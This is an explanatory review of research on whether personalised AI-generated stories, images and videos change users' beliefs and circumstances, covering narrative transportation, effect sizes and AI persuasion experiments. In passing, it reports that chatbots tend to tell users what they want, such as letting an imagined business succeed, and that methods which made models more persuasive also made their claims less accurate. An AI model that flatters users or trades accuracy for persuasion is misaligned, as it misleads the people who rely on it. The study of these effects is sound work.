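# Whether personalised generated media can shape users' real-world beliefs and circumstances

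## What personalised generated media are and what it would mean for them to change a life

Personalised generated media are stories, images, audio, video or interactive fiction that an AI system makes for one user, using information about that user. The tools for making them reached the general public after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests (prompts) with newly written text. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted more than 700 million weekly users by the end of July 2025. Other systems make pictures, voices and film clips in much the same way, within seconds or minutes. It is an open question whether such works change what their users believe, remember and do, and whether they also change users' circumstances, meaning the facts of their lives outside the work, such as income, health, relationships,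 employment and legal position.

People often conflate three properties of these works: they are machine-made, they fit the user, and they arrive on demand. Each can occur without the others. A novel that an author drafts with a chatbot and sells to the public is machine-made but isn't fitted to any particular reader. A birthday poem from a friend fits its reader closely, but no AI is involved and the reader doesn't choose when it arrives. A streaming service delivers films on demand, but every viewer of a film gets the same one. A chatbot's story about a dragon, finished ten seconds after a user asks for it, is both machine-made and on demand, yet it reflects almost nothing about that user except a wish to read about dragons.

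Separating these properties matters because it is easy to credit one with another's effect. Someone who reads three hundred stories in a year because she can always get a new one in ten seconds may change because of the quantity alone, and giving the heroine her name may add nothing. Tailoring means changing a message or work to fit facts about the recipient. The tailoring increment is the effect of a tailored work minus the effect of an equally good untailored one.

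A personalised short story might have a heroine with the reader's job, town and debts. A personalised picture might be the user's own photograph, aged by thirty years. Audio might be a pep talk in a copy of the user's voice, and a video might show a user who is terrified of public speaking giving a calm speech. In interactive fiction, the user types her own character's next line and the system replies as another character. Character.AI is a large commercial service for interactive fiction. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of its users' Reddit posts, describes people using it to extend their own plots, get past writer's block and replay television storylines with different endings.

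### The chain from a work to a life

Ruth, an invented user, is 43 and runs the payroll for a county council. The job is secure, but she is tired of it. Each night she asks a chatbot for a new episode about a woman like her who leaves such a job to restore furniture. She has told the chatbot her salary, the size of her mortgage and what her husband thinks of the plan. For the episodes to change her life through her mind, they have to hold her attention, that attention has to alter a belief or a memory, that change has to lead her to act, and the action has to change her circumstances.

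Attention is the easiest link to document. The service's logs would show when Ruth opens the episodes and how long she stays with them, and a questionnaire could measure her absorption in them, which psychologists call transportation. The logs alone would not show that the episodes had changed her beliefs or circumstances.

A change of belief might be that Ruth used to guess that half of new workshops survive three years, and now guesses four in five. A change of memory might be that she recalls a colleague who resigned and did well, when that colleague existed only in episode 30. To show that the episodes changed her belief, a researcher needs her answers from before and after, along with the answers of comparable people who never saw them. To show that they changed her memory, the researcher also needs an independent record of what happened.

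Most of what researchers collect at this point is self-reported attitude, such as Ruth's rating of seven out of ten for the statement "I would be happier working for myself". Such ratings are easy to collect but easily biased, since people often guess what the researcher hopes to find and usually answer minutes after the last page. A stated intention, such as Ruth saying she will give notice by June, is slightly stronger evidence, but it doesn't commit her to anything. Observed behaviour would be her resignation letter or a withdrawal from her savings, which a researcher can check against records. A resignation is a single event, whereas a lasting change in circumstances would appear in her income, pension, working hours and health a year or more later, compared with those of similar people. That change could be for the better or for the worse. Whether the influence behind it was manipulation,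 in the sense of getting around her judgement, is a separate question from whether the influence occurred.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, with Ruth asking for stories about leaving because she is already thinking about it. If she resigns in the spring, the episodes may have reflected a decision she was going to make anyway. The episodes could also change her circumstances without changing her beliefs, since an hour of them every night is an hour less of sleep and may come with a monthly subscription.

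### Experiments and the size of an effect

A randomised experiment accounts for people who would have resigned anyway. Suppose a researcher recruits 400 office workers who are tired of secure jobs and randomly assigns them to two groups of 200. For three months, one group receives nightly episodes fitted to their own lives, while the control group receives equally well-written episodes about a stranger in a different trade. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average in everything, including how close their members already were to resigning. If a later difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance, the fitted episodes caused it.

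Giving the control group stories about strangers isolates the added effect of tailoring. If the control group received no stories, the experiment would measure the combined effect of tailoring, storytelling and a nightly routine, so even a large effect might have nothing to do with the personal details.

At the end, everyone rates their agreement with the statement "I would be better off working for myself" from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the personalised group 54. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much people's scores vary anyway, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the SD here is 20, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD, and the average reader of personalised episodes scores higher than about 58 of every 100 control readers. Expressing the effect in SDs also makes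 it possible to compare this result with an experiment that used a seven-point scale.

The difference in resignations is measured in another unit, the percentage point. A year later, 12 of the 200 control readers (6%) and 18 of the 200 readers of personalised episodes (9%) have left their jobs. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a gap of 3 percentage points. A press release could correctly describe the same gap as a 50% increase, which sounds much bigger.

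Chance could also have produced the difference in resignations. With groups of this size, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data (the 95% confidence interval) runs from a resignation rate about 2 percentage points lower to one about 8 points higher. The researcher would need to follow roughly 1,200 people in each group for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 6% and 9%. The attitude result needs only one questionnaire, and it just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance with 200 people in each group. On cost alone, we should expect far more experiments on what people say about their jobs than on whether they leave them.

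### How much people already use AI for fiction

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed 573,453 English-language conversations with the models behind ChatGPT and found requests for fiction in 195,271 of them, or 34%. The requests covered original stories, scripts, role-play, erotica and fanfiction, which is amateur writing about characters from existing works. The three researchers defined fiction broadly enough to include a "what if" question about a television character. About half of the fiction conversations were fanfiction, and just over a quarter were sexually explicit. An AI model did most of the sorting, using the first three exchanges of each conversation. When the researchers checked it against 300 conversations they had labelled by hand, they agreed with 97% of its fiction labels, and it had found 94% of the conversations they had labelled as fiction.

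The conversations come from WildChat, a public dataset introduced in *WildChat* (2024). From April 2023 into spring 2024, the Allen Institute for AI ran two free chatbots, one on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and data. Users didn't need an account, but in exchange for free use they agreed twice to let the institute collect and publish what they typed. This produced over a million conversations, about half in English.

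Two per cent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. The lower figure is the better guide to how common interest in fiction was among users.

Those people were not typical chatbot users. By the Allen Institute for AI's own account, they were mostly developers or others connected with the IT sector, and anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later and larger WildChat release with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot, and found that WildChat was heavily skewed towards practised "power" users. By the end of the periods studied, generating text made up 55.3% of tasks in WildChat and 11.6% in Copilot.

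OpenAI's internal data show a similar pattern. In a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer accounts, Chatterji and colleagues found that fiction was the least common of five kinds of writing, and that games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages. But consumers sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 0.4% would be about ten million a day. The sample also omits anyone who gave an age under 18. This is a serious gap for this subject because Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users and, according to a source cited by Gupta and colleagues, more than half of them belong to Generation Z or the younger Generation Alpha.

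Some WildChat users had habits similar to Ruth's. Gupta and colleagues use the term "infinite story demanders" for people who ask for the same story, or nearly the same, for weeks or months. The most prolific of them started one scene, in which a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labour, thousands of times, and got a slightly different ending each time. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, an average of about 42% of each person's opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats. For the top two per cent, the figure was 69%. All of this fiction was made on demand to the user's taste, but the 34% is not a count of stories built, like Ruth's, from facts about the user's own life.

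None of this is evidence of influence either. The logs record what users typed and what came back, with no control group and no measure of anyone's beliefs before or after. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know who the users are, why they generate fiction or whether they show it to anyone. The repetition is also ambiguous, since a person may ask again because they loved the last version or because it was no good. Their essay's closest example of a changed circumstance is the time lost by a Reddit user who reported spending an entire week generating stories, and this does not show a change in belief.

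Heavy users may also have been different from the start. In the Copilot data, Hicke and Tomlinson found that the people who became the most active users already behaved differently early on, and that individual habits barely changed over six months. If the same is true of fiction, a comparison of nightly story readers with everyone else would mostly reflect differences that existed before the reading began.

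### What researchers expect from fiction that readers generate for themselves

Researchers have predicted far more about how personalised generated media could change lives than they have measured. In *When a Dialog becomes a Monologue*, a discussion between a cultural anthropologist and a computational linguist, Jerrentrup and Villalba (2025) discuss the reader who chooses to generate fiction in order to read it. The main benefit they foresee is control over painful material. A reader who longs for children and has none could keep births out of her novels. Someone afraid of spiders could begin with a story about a friendly one and add more as the fear eases, much as a behavioural therapist would. They expect little benefit for a user who types "tell a story" and leaves the rest to the machine.

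In a second study, *To Prompt or Not to Prompt*, Jerrentrup and Villalba (2026) interviewed nearly twenty people in groups, used such systems themselves for several months and surveyed 65 students at a German university. Only a third of the students knew that one could generate personalised fiction, and none had done it. The findings are therefore informed guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that their analysis relies on assumptions. Their own use of the systems suggested a benefit that is directly relevant to Ruth. A character who closely resembles the reader may let her see her situation from outside and accept criticism that she would resent from a person.

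They also worry about filter bubbles, solitude and the loss of shared stories. Gupta and colleagues share the worry, and use the term "solipsistic reader-writer" for someone who directs and consumes a story with no other human involved. A novelist might have let the furniture business fail, but Ruth's chatbot probably will not unless she asks, because, as Gupta and colleagues note, developers train these models to give users what they want. Jerrentrup and Villalba think a reader is more likely to encounter real criticism of herself if the fiction encourages new perspectives, or if she is already open to them, as a patient in psychotherapy may be.

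## How stories change what people believe

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs, attitudes or intentions caused by a story. Psychologists studied speeches, advertisements and editorials for half a century before they paid much attention to novels and films. They now usually explain a story's effect by transportation, or absorption in the story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced a questionnaire to measure it. Green and Brock took the idea from Richard Gerrig, who in 1993 compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back somewhat changed.

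Their theory covers public narratives, meaning stories that many people can meet in the same form. Nobody in their experiments read anything personalised.

### The steps of transportation

Green and Brock define transportation as a process in which attention, imagery and feeling all become focused on the events of a story. Suppose that Ruth, the payroll manager who dreams of restoring furniture, is transported by an ordinary published novel about a woman who opens a workshop. She pictures the workshop, worries when the heroine's bank rings, and stops noticing the television in the next room. She also stops thinking about some facts that don't fit the story, such as the two craft shops that closed in her town last year.

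An absorbed reader also argues back less. When people think hard about an editorial, they compare its claims with what they already know, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. Green and Brock think transported readers don't evaluate a story this way. The novel shows one new workshop surviving without claiming that most do, so Ruth has no sentence to dispute, and stopping to look for one would spoil her enjoyment. Green and Brock suggest her beliefs might also change because a vivid story may feel a little like direct experience, from which people form strong attitudes, and because her fondness for the heroine may give the heroine's opinions extra weight.

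If all this happens, Ruth closes the book with a higher estimate of a new workshop's chances than she had when she opened it.

Later research suggests that readers absorbed in a story don't always leave their own lives behind. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review co-written by one of the theory's originators, describes absorption that rises and falls, with viewers of film excerpts most attentive at the suspenseful moments. It also cites work by Tchernev and colleagues in which the most transported people thought more about themselves and the real world. A story can bring back memories that agree with it, which then strengthen its message. But if a reader's own experience contradicts the story, she may become critical and lose her absorption. A story built from Ruth's life could therefore influence her more than a stranger's story if it gets her life right, or much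 less if it gets her life wrong.

### Green and Brock's experiments

The questionnaire has 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 to 7, so total scores run from 15 to 105. Most of the statements concern absorption, such as how easily the reader could picture events or how often her mind wandered. Two statements, "The events in the narrative are relevant to my everyday life" and "The events in the narrative have changed my life", are a problem when the scale is used on personalised media. A story that included Ruth's job and mortgage would score higher on relevance even if it bored her.

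For their first three experiments, Green and Brock used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story adapted from Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die*. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, to death at a shopping mall she is visiting with her older sister. The story implies that malls are dangerous, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust, though it contains no argument about public policy.

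In Experiment 1, 97 undergraduates read it, answered questions about those beliefs and filled in the transportation scale. The researchers split them into two groups at the median transportation score. The more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more frequent, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index of two questions. They were also more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients, scoring 95.93 against 87.45 on a scale that ran to 120. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, though the one about patients narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups did not differ reliably on the questions about justice.

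These results compare more and less absorbed readers of the same story, with no group that read nothing. People who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. To check, Green and Brock asked another 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those earlier beliefs didn't predict who became absorbed, but absorption did predict how much beliefs about patients and justice changed. This is some evidence that prior beliefs don't explain the difference, but the sample was small, and emotional people might be both more easily absorbed in a story and more easily persuaded by it.

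In Experiment 2, the researchers tried to change how absorbed students became in the story. They told some of the 69 students to immerse themselves as an actor would, some simply to pay attention, and some to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old. Average transportation was 73.85, 70.72 and 65.00 respectively, but the difference did not reach significance, and the instructions had no significant effect on beliefs. Several of the students looking for hard words said they had tried to do the task but got caught up in the story.

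The same experiment produced the most direct evidence about arguing back. After reading, the students went through the text again and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The less absorbed half circled 10.5 on average, and the more absorbed half circled 4.1. This fits the theory well, but the readers were again not randomly assigned to be more or less absorbed, and they circled the false notes after finishing the story, not while reading it.

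Experiment 3 was the largest of the four, with 274 students. Its more and less absorbed readers differed by 0.16 to 0.36 SD, depending on the belief. The gaps were smaller than in Experiment 1 for beliefs about violence and psychiatric patients, and larger for beliefs about justice. Experiment 4 used 258 students and a different story, in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an ice floe. This time the instructions did reduce transportation, from an average of 63.81 to 58.97, and readers also agreed less with what the story implied. This experiment provides the best evidence of the four on whether absorption changes beliefs, because the researchers altered the level of absorption instead of leaving it to the readers. However, an instruction to read in a detached way may change other things besides absorption.

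Labelling the story as fact or fiction made hardly any difference to its effect on readers. In Experiment 1, readers were equally absorbed and equally persuaded whether the text was presented as a newspaper report or a magazine short story. About a third of them couldn't say afterwards which version they had read. Among those who could, the fiction had slightly more effect on one belief, but in Experiment 2 the supposed news report had more effect on two others. These results give little reason to think that Ruth is safe because she knows her chatbot makes things up.

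### Taking a character's side, and picking up false facts

Another possible explanation, closely related to transportation, is identification, in which a reader temporarily takes on a character's perspective and goals. Green and Appel note that the two often occur together but that researchers can distinguish them, and that several studies have found that identification plays a role in attitude change. If the furniture novel were rewritten from the point of view of the bank manager who thinks the loan is a mistake, a reader could be just as absorbed. But if identification is what changes her attitudes, she should come away more cautious about small businesses, because she has taken on the manager's perspective.

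Another explanation requires much less of the reader. In 1991 Gerrig and Deborah Prentice showed that people who read a piece of fiction came to believe some of its incidental claims about the real world, including false ones, such as that mental illness is contagious. Green and Brock connect this with Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe whatever they read by default and that disbelieving takes a separate effort. On that theory, a passing remark by a minor character is enough to change what a reader believes. A character in Ruth's episode might say that a council pension can be cashed in at 45 without penalty, and Ruth might remember the claim long after she has forgotten who said it.

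Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and Need for Affect in Narrative Persuasion*, cite six experiments for the conclusion that fiction can change real beliefs even when its characters and events are invented. Some earlier evidence suggested that people store facts from a story separately from what they know about the world, but later experiments, including these six, have mostly contradicted that.

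The two explanations can both be true. If disbelief takes effort, then an absorbed reader, who doesn't want to stop and check, will make less of it. It may help, too, that absorbing stories seem realistic. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man who goes to a reunion of his college fraternity, and the more transported they were, the more realistic they found the story. (The correlation doesn't reveal which came first.)

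### How large the effects are

The main meta-analysis on exposure to stories, published by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard in 2016, averaged the results of many studies. For beliefs, it found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and agreement with it, across 37 studies and 7,376 people. With two groups of equal size, that amounts to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, which would mean the average person exposed to a story agrees with it more than roughly 64 of every 100 people who weren't. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, but the behaviour result came from only five studies with 978 people.

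In 2014, Tom van Laer and colleagues had pooled 132 results from 76 articles to study what makes people become absorbed in a story and what accompanies that absorption. Their results relate how absorbed people were to how they responded, so they have the same problem as Green and Brock's first experiment, which is that the absorbed and the unabsorbed are different people. Only Braddock and Dillard's figures measure the effect of encountering a story at all.

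Both averages are probably somewhat too high. Journals have traditionally preferred positive results, so an experiment in which a story changed nothing was more likely to go unpublished. Small studies add to the bias because they reach significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect. In Green and Brock's work, for example, the violence result in Experiment 1 was borderline, with a p-value of exactly 0.05, and their summary of belief differences uses one-tailed tests, which halve the p-value when the difference goes in the predicted direction. Averaging many such studies removes a lot of noise but doesn't correct for the missing unpublished results.

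A different kind of evidence comes from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where someone posts an opinion, invites others to argue against it, and awards a symbol called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, trained language models on 620 hand-labelled posts and comments and used them to rate how story-like 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015 were. After allowing for comment length and differences between users, they found that a comment one standard deviation more story-like than average had 57% higher odds of earning a delta. About 11 in every 1,000 comments received a delta, so the increase is roughly from 11 to 18 in 1,000.

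They also asked which features of a story were associated with success. Clear characters and a well-ordered sequence of events mattered little. Curiosity, the sense that some detail about the past is missing, mattered most (82% higher odds), and suspense was a distant second. More surprise was associated with slightly lower odds, but the association became positive when the researchers recorded surprise simply as present or absent, so little can be concluded about surprise.

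A strength of this study is that people said they had changed their minds without being prompted, in arguments they had started themselves. But the stories were not assigned at random, so a nurse who tells a story about her work may win an argument about hospitals because she knows about hospitals. The human annotators agreed only modestly about which comments contained a story, and two earlier studies of the same forum, one of them by Nabhani, had found weaker links between storytelling and persuasion. Nabhani and colleagues attribute the difference to treating storytelling as a matter of degree. This explanation is plausible, but it means the result depends on how storytelling is measured.

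### Whether the effects last

Most experiments measure beliefs within minutes of people finishing a story, but in 2007 Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported that a story's influence was larger after two weeks. They gave people a fictional story containing true or false claims and tested their beliefs either immediately or two weeks later. Readers' certainty about their beliefs dipped immediately after reading but had recovered two weeks later.

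Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that right after reading, a person knows the claim came from a novel and discounts it a little, but a fortnight later she remembers the claim and not where she read it. This possibility is unsettling for someone who reads invented stories about her own plans every night, but the evidence for it comes from an experiment with only 81 people, which is too few to estimate how much the effect grows.

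Later evidence suggests that how the effect changes over time depends on the content. *(Un-)scientifically Spun* (Banerjee and Momsen, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Diamond and Urbanski that followed readers of news articles about climate change for eight weeks. Pessimistic and optimistic articles both raised readers' concern. The increase from pessimistic articles was still there at the end, but the increase from optimistic ones faded. The articles weren't fiction and the differences were small, but they are a reason not to assume that effects always grow or always fade.

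People may also prolong a story's effect themselves. Green and Appel describe research on readers who, after finishing a story, imagine themselves in its world, invent other endings or write fanfiction. In some of these studies, absorption was linked to belief through memories that the story had brought back and that seemed to confirm it. The WildChat users who asked for fanfiction were doing something similar, whether or not it affected their beliefs.

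### Stories written by AI

Nearly all of this research used texts by human writers, and most of it predates chatbots that can produce a readable story. There is no obvious reason a machine-written story couldn't work the same way, since the theory concerns what happens in the reader. But the quality of the writing matters. When Green and Brock rewrote "Murder at the Mall" so that Katie gets the giggles watching a clown blow bubbles instead of dying, the average transportation score fell from 73.94 to 62.31. Liam O'Flaherty's "The Sniper", an anthologised classic, scored about as high as the original murder story, while a story that researchers had written for experiments scored 60.20.

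In autumn 2023, Banerjee and Momsen asked 2,346 adults in the United States to rate from 0 to 100 how harmful current levels of carbon dioxide are, before and after reading one short passage written by ChatGPT. Passages that stressed the damage raised average concern from 63.6 to 69.6. Passages that stressed the benefits of carbon dioxide lowered it from 64.7 to 46.1, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is a large drop for one short passage. Inconclusive passages did not change the average. Participants over about 45 changed their ratings more than younger ones, in both directions.

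Participants could then work through up to ten pages of tedious number-spotting, and each page they solved could earn a €3 donation to a carbon-offset charity. The researchers paid out with a probability of 1%. The passages made no significant difference to how people responded. In all six groups, between 80% and 84% of people agreed to start, and they solved about four pages on average, whether they had just read that carbon dioxide was harmful or beneficial. Banerjee and Momsen suggest that people still acted on long-held beliefs, even though the number they had just typed had changed.

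Another possibility is that participants' beliefs changed less than their answers did. They answered the same question twice within minutes, with a one-sided passage in between, and some may have given the answer the passage seemed to call for. In either case, the experiment shows that AI-written text can shift stated beliefs a long way without a change in behaviour following. It is weaker evidence about fiction. The researchers call their passages narratives because they tie facts together into a conclusion, but the passages have no character to worry about and little for a reader to be transported into. Everyone in a group read the same passage, and no group read a human-written version.

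A direct comparison of human and AI authors would need to give both the same plot, and even then they might tell it differently. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, found that they differ in how they develop tension and humour. When asked to continue stand-up comedy routines, language models tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas human comedians spend time on the set-up. The researchers then trained a small model on human stories to predict how funny or suspenseful the next segment should be, and had a larger model write the segment to match. This brought the pattern 12% to 35% closer to that of the human originals.

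The ChangeMyView data suggest that curiosity and suspense make stories persuasive in arguments. If so, a language model that can't leave a question open is at a disadvantage. This inference is uncertain because Li and colleagues didn't measure persuasion, and they mostly relied on another language model to rate suspense and humour, after checking it against ten human readers. Their results also suggest that the disadvantage can be partly fixed.

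Who readers believe wrote a story could matter separately from who actually wrote it. A researcher could test this by giving some readers a human-written story and others an AI-written one, and telling half of each group that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. An effect of the label would then show up even when the label was false. Banerjee and Momsen told their participants nothing about the source, so their results cannot be used to answer this question. The closest evidence in Green and Brock's work is that labelling a story as fact or fiction didn't change much. This evidence is only loosely related, because readers are used to being moved by things that didn't happen, and may feel differently about being moved by something that nobody felt. The question hardly arises in this form for Ruth, since she asked a chatbot for the story and knows what wrote it.

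### Whether video adds force

*Let's Get Reel* (Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Lauren Sukin, 2026) reports an experiment on foreign-policy attitudes. It compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a similar long text with AI-generated images, and the short written scenario that survey researchers normally use. Before collecting data, the researchers registered their prediction that video would persuade better than text.

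The video did no better than the long text alone at arousing feelings or shifting policy preferences. If anything, it did slightly worse than the text with pictures. All three long versions beat the short scenario on everything except how attentive people were. So length and detail seem to have mattered more than moving images, at least for this material. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and failing to detect a difference doesn't rule out a small one. The scenarios were also made for a survey, so the result may not apply to films people choose to watch.

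In a Utah Valley University report, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure about housing assistance. Each person then watched one of four videos, real or AI-generated, for or against the measure, and answered again. The change in opinion didn't differ significantly between the real and AI-generated versions, and the researchers concluded that the deepfakes influenced opinion "just as effectively as real media".

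The way the researchers measured change makes that conclusion hard to support. They recorded the size of each person's shift but ignored its direction. If a video in favour of the measure moved half its viewers one step towards yes and the other half one step towards no, the average change would be a full step, even though there was no net shift towards either side. People also tend to give slightly different answers when they hear the same question twice, and this counts as change too. The report describes no group that answered twice without watching a video, so this background movement can't be subtracted. The real and synthetic videos may have been equally persuasive or equally unpersuasive.

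The findings on detection don't depend on that calculation. After recording the second vote, Amacher and colleagues told participants the video might have been synthetic and asked them to judge whether it was. Only 16.4% of those who had watched a synthetic video identified it, while 58.7% thought it was real. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better overall than people who said they weren't familiar at all. An AI label would therefore have told most of these viewers something they didn't know. The study can't show whether a label would have changed their votes, because they were told the video might be synthetic only after the second vote.

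## How much fitting a message to the person adds

In nearly all the experiments on stories and video, everyone in a group read or watched the same thing. Ruth's chatbot, however, writes her episodes around her own life. Researchers have studied whether personal details make a message more persuasive, but mostly in advertisements, political arguments and advice, and much less in stories.

### How a system tailors a message

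To fit a message to someone, a system needs facts about them, which it can ask for or infer from other data. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) cites algorithms that estimate personality from Facebook Likes, profile pictures and credit card spending. Ruth typed her salary and mortgage into the chatbot herself, so it didn't have to infer them.

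The system then turns the facts into a profile that a language model can use. For a trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) gave people a questionnaire that took a median of 26 minutes and had a language model rewrite the answers as a plain-language description. For example, a score of four out of five on one scale became "often stays on task".

Finally, the profile has to affect what the model writes. The simplest way is to put it in the prompt, with the instructions that come before the user's first message. A system with memory works similarly, but it summarises each conversation and adds the summary to the instructions for the next one, so the profile grows with use.

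A third way is to train the model on personal data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in two forms in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained some chatbots on past conversations together with each participant's opinions, age, gender and politics. For others, they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the same information which of at least 12 possible replies would change that person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply.

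### The tailoring increment

To measure how much tailoring adds, researchers need to compare a tailored message with an equally good untailored one. Suppose three groups of people rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that their town should build a tram line. The first group reads nothing about trams and averages 50. The second reads a good general argument and averages 58. The third reads a version fitted to each person's age, job and politics, and averages 59. The general argument moved opinion by 8 points and the tailored one by 9, so tailoring added 1 point. A headline saying that personalised AI messages shift opinion by 9 points would be accurate, but readers could wrongly credit the whole shift to personalisation.

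A study of a few hundred people will usually miss an increment this small. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 20 points, the generic message's effect is 0.4 SD, and a study with about 100 people in each group has a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The extra point from tailoring is 0.05 SD, and a study needs about 6,300 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. Fewer people are needed if the study also asks everyone's opinion beforehand.

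The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. A fourth group might read a tram argument written for somebody quite unlike them and average 55. The gap between the well-fitted and badly fitted versions would be 4 points, but 3 of those would come from the bad fit. An experiment that compared only these two versions would make tailoring look four times as useful as it is.

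### Advertisements and political arguments

This problem affects one of the first influential results on AI tailoring. Matz and colleagues asked GPT-3 to write pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". In their first study, 120 people said which advertisement in each pair was more effective. Each standard deviation (SD) of extraversion went with a 0.40 SD stronger preference for the extravert's version. Openness to experience and conscientiousness gave similar results, but agreeableness did not. The same three relationships held in a repeat with 471 people, but were weaker, at 0.16 to 0.29 SD. They also held when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements to appeal to particular personalities, which matters for Ruth because she knows that her episodes are about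 her.

These two studies show that a one-line prompt can produce an advertisement that suits some people better than others. They don't show how much tailoring adds, because they didn't test a generic advertisement or measure people's opinions of iPhones before and after. Later studies in the same paper used other measures, including how much people would pay for a product.

A debate experiment produced a much larger figure. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person in short rounds. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was 81.7% more likely than a human debater to increase the opponent's agreement, according to the summary by Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They add that GPT-4 did better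 with the information than without it. But the 81.7% compares GPT-4 using personal data with a human, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 had anyway.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, directly compared tailored and generic messages. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read a single message tailored to their own survey answers. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation, and control groups received no persuasion. The generic and tailored messages both moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that the tailored message would do better, but they found no evidence that it did. Their experiments could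 reliably detect a difference of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller one.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, were large enough to detect a small effect of personalisation. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion across all methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method in any of the studies added more than one point. A model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by about 8.3 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth of that effect.

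Other changes made more difference. An instruction to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, although they were the same size and differed only in post-training, which is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. (The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.)

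The 0.43 points measure only the gain from extra personal information. The chatbots without a profile could still read and respond to everything the participant typed, so the total gain from adjusting to the person could be larger. In the same studies, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and some of that advantage may have come from answering the particular doubts a person raised. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation, though their conversations were short.

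An earlier null result points the same way. Hackenburg and Margetts found that fitting political messages to people's demographics made them no more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that this didn't prove AI personalisation ineffective, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. They expected that later experiments might find an advantage, and the 0.43 points are a small one.

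### Donations, and messages fitted to the wrong person

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured what people did with a bonus of only ten cents. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could divide the bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Two of the six posts were generic, two were fitted to the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and two were fitted to someone who differed in all four. For example, a religious, conservative man of 65 might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

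In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise a statistically significant amount more than generic ones. In the second, they raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

It isn't clear why tailoring helped only in the second experiment. The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, but the human writers in the second were new. Caffier and colleagues had asked them to write for people like themselves and offered prizes for the best posts. But the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so better human writing isn't an obvious explanation. The different results may be due to chance. In the second experiment, all six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so tailoring may have moved money from one charity to another without making anyone more generous.

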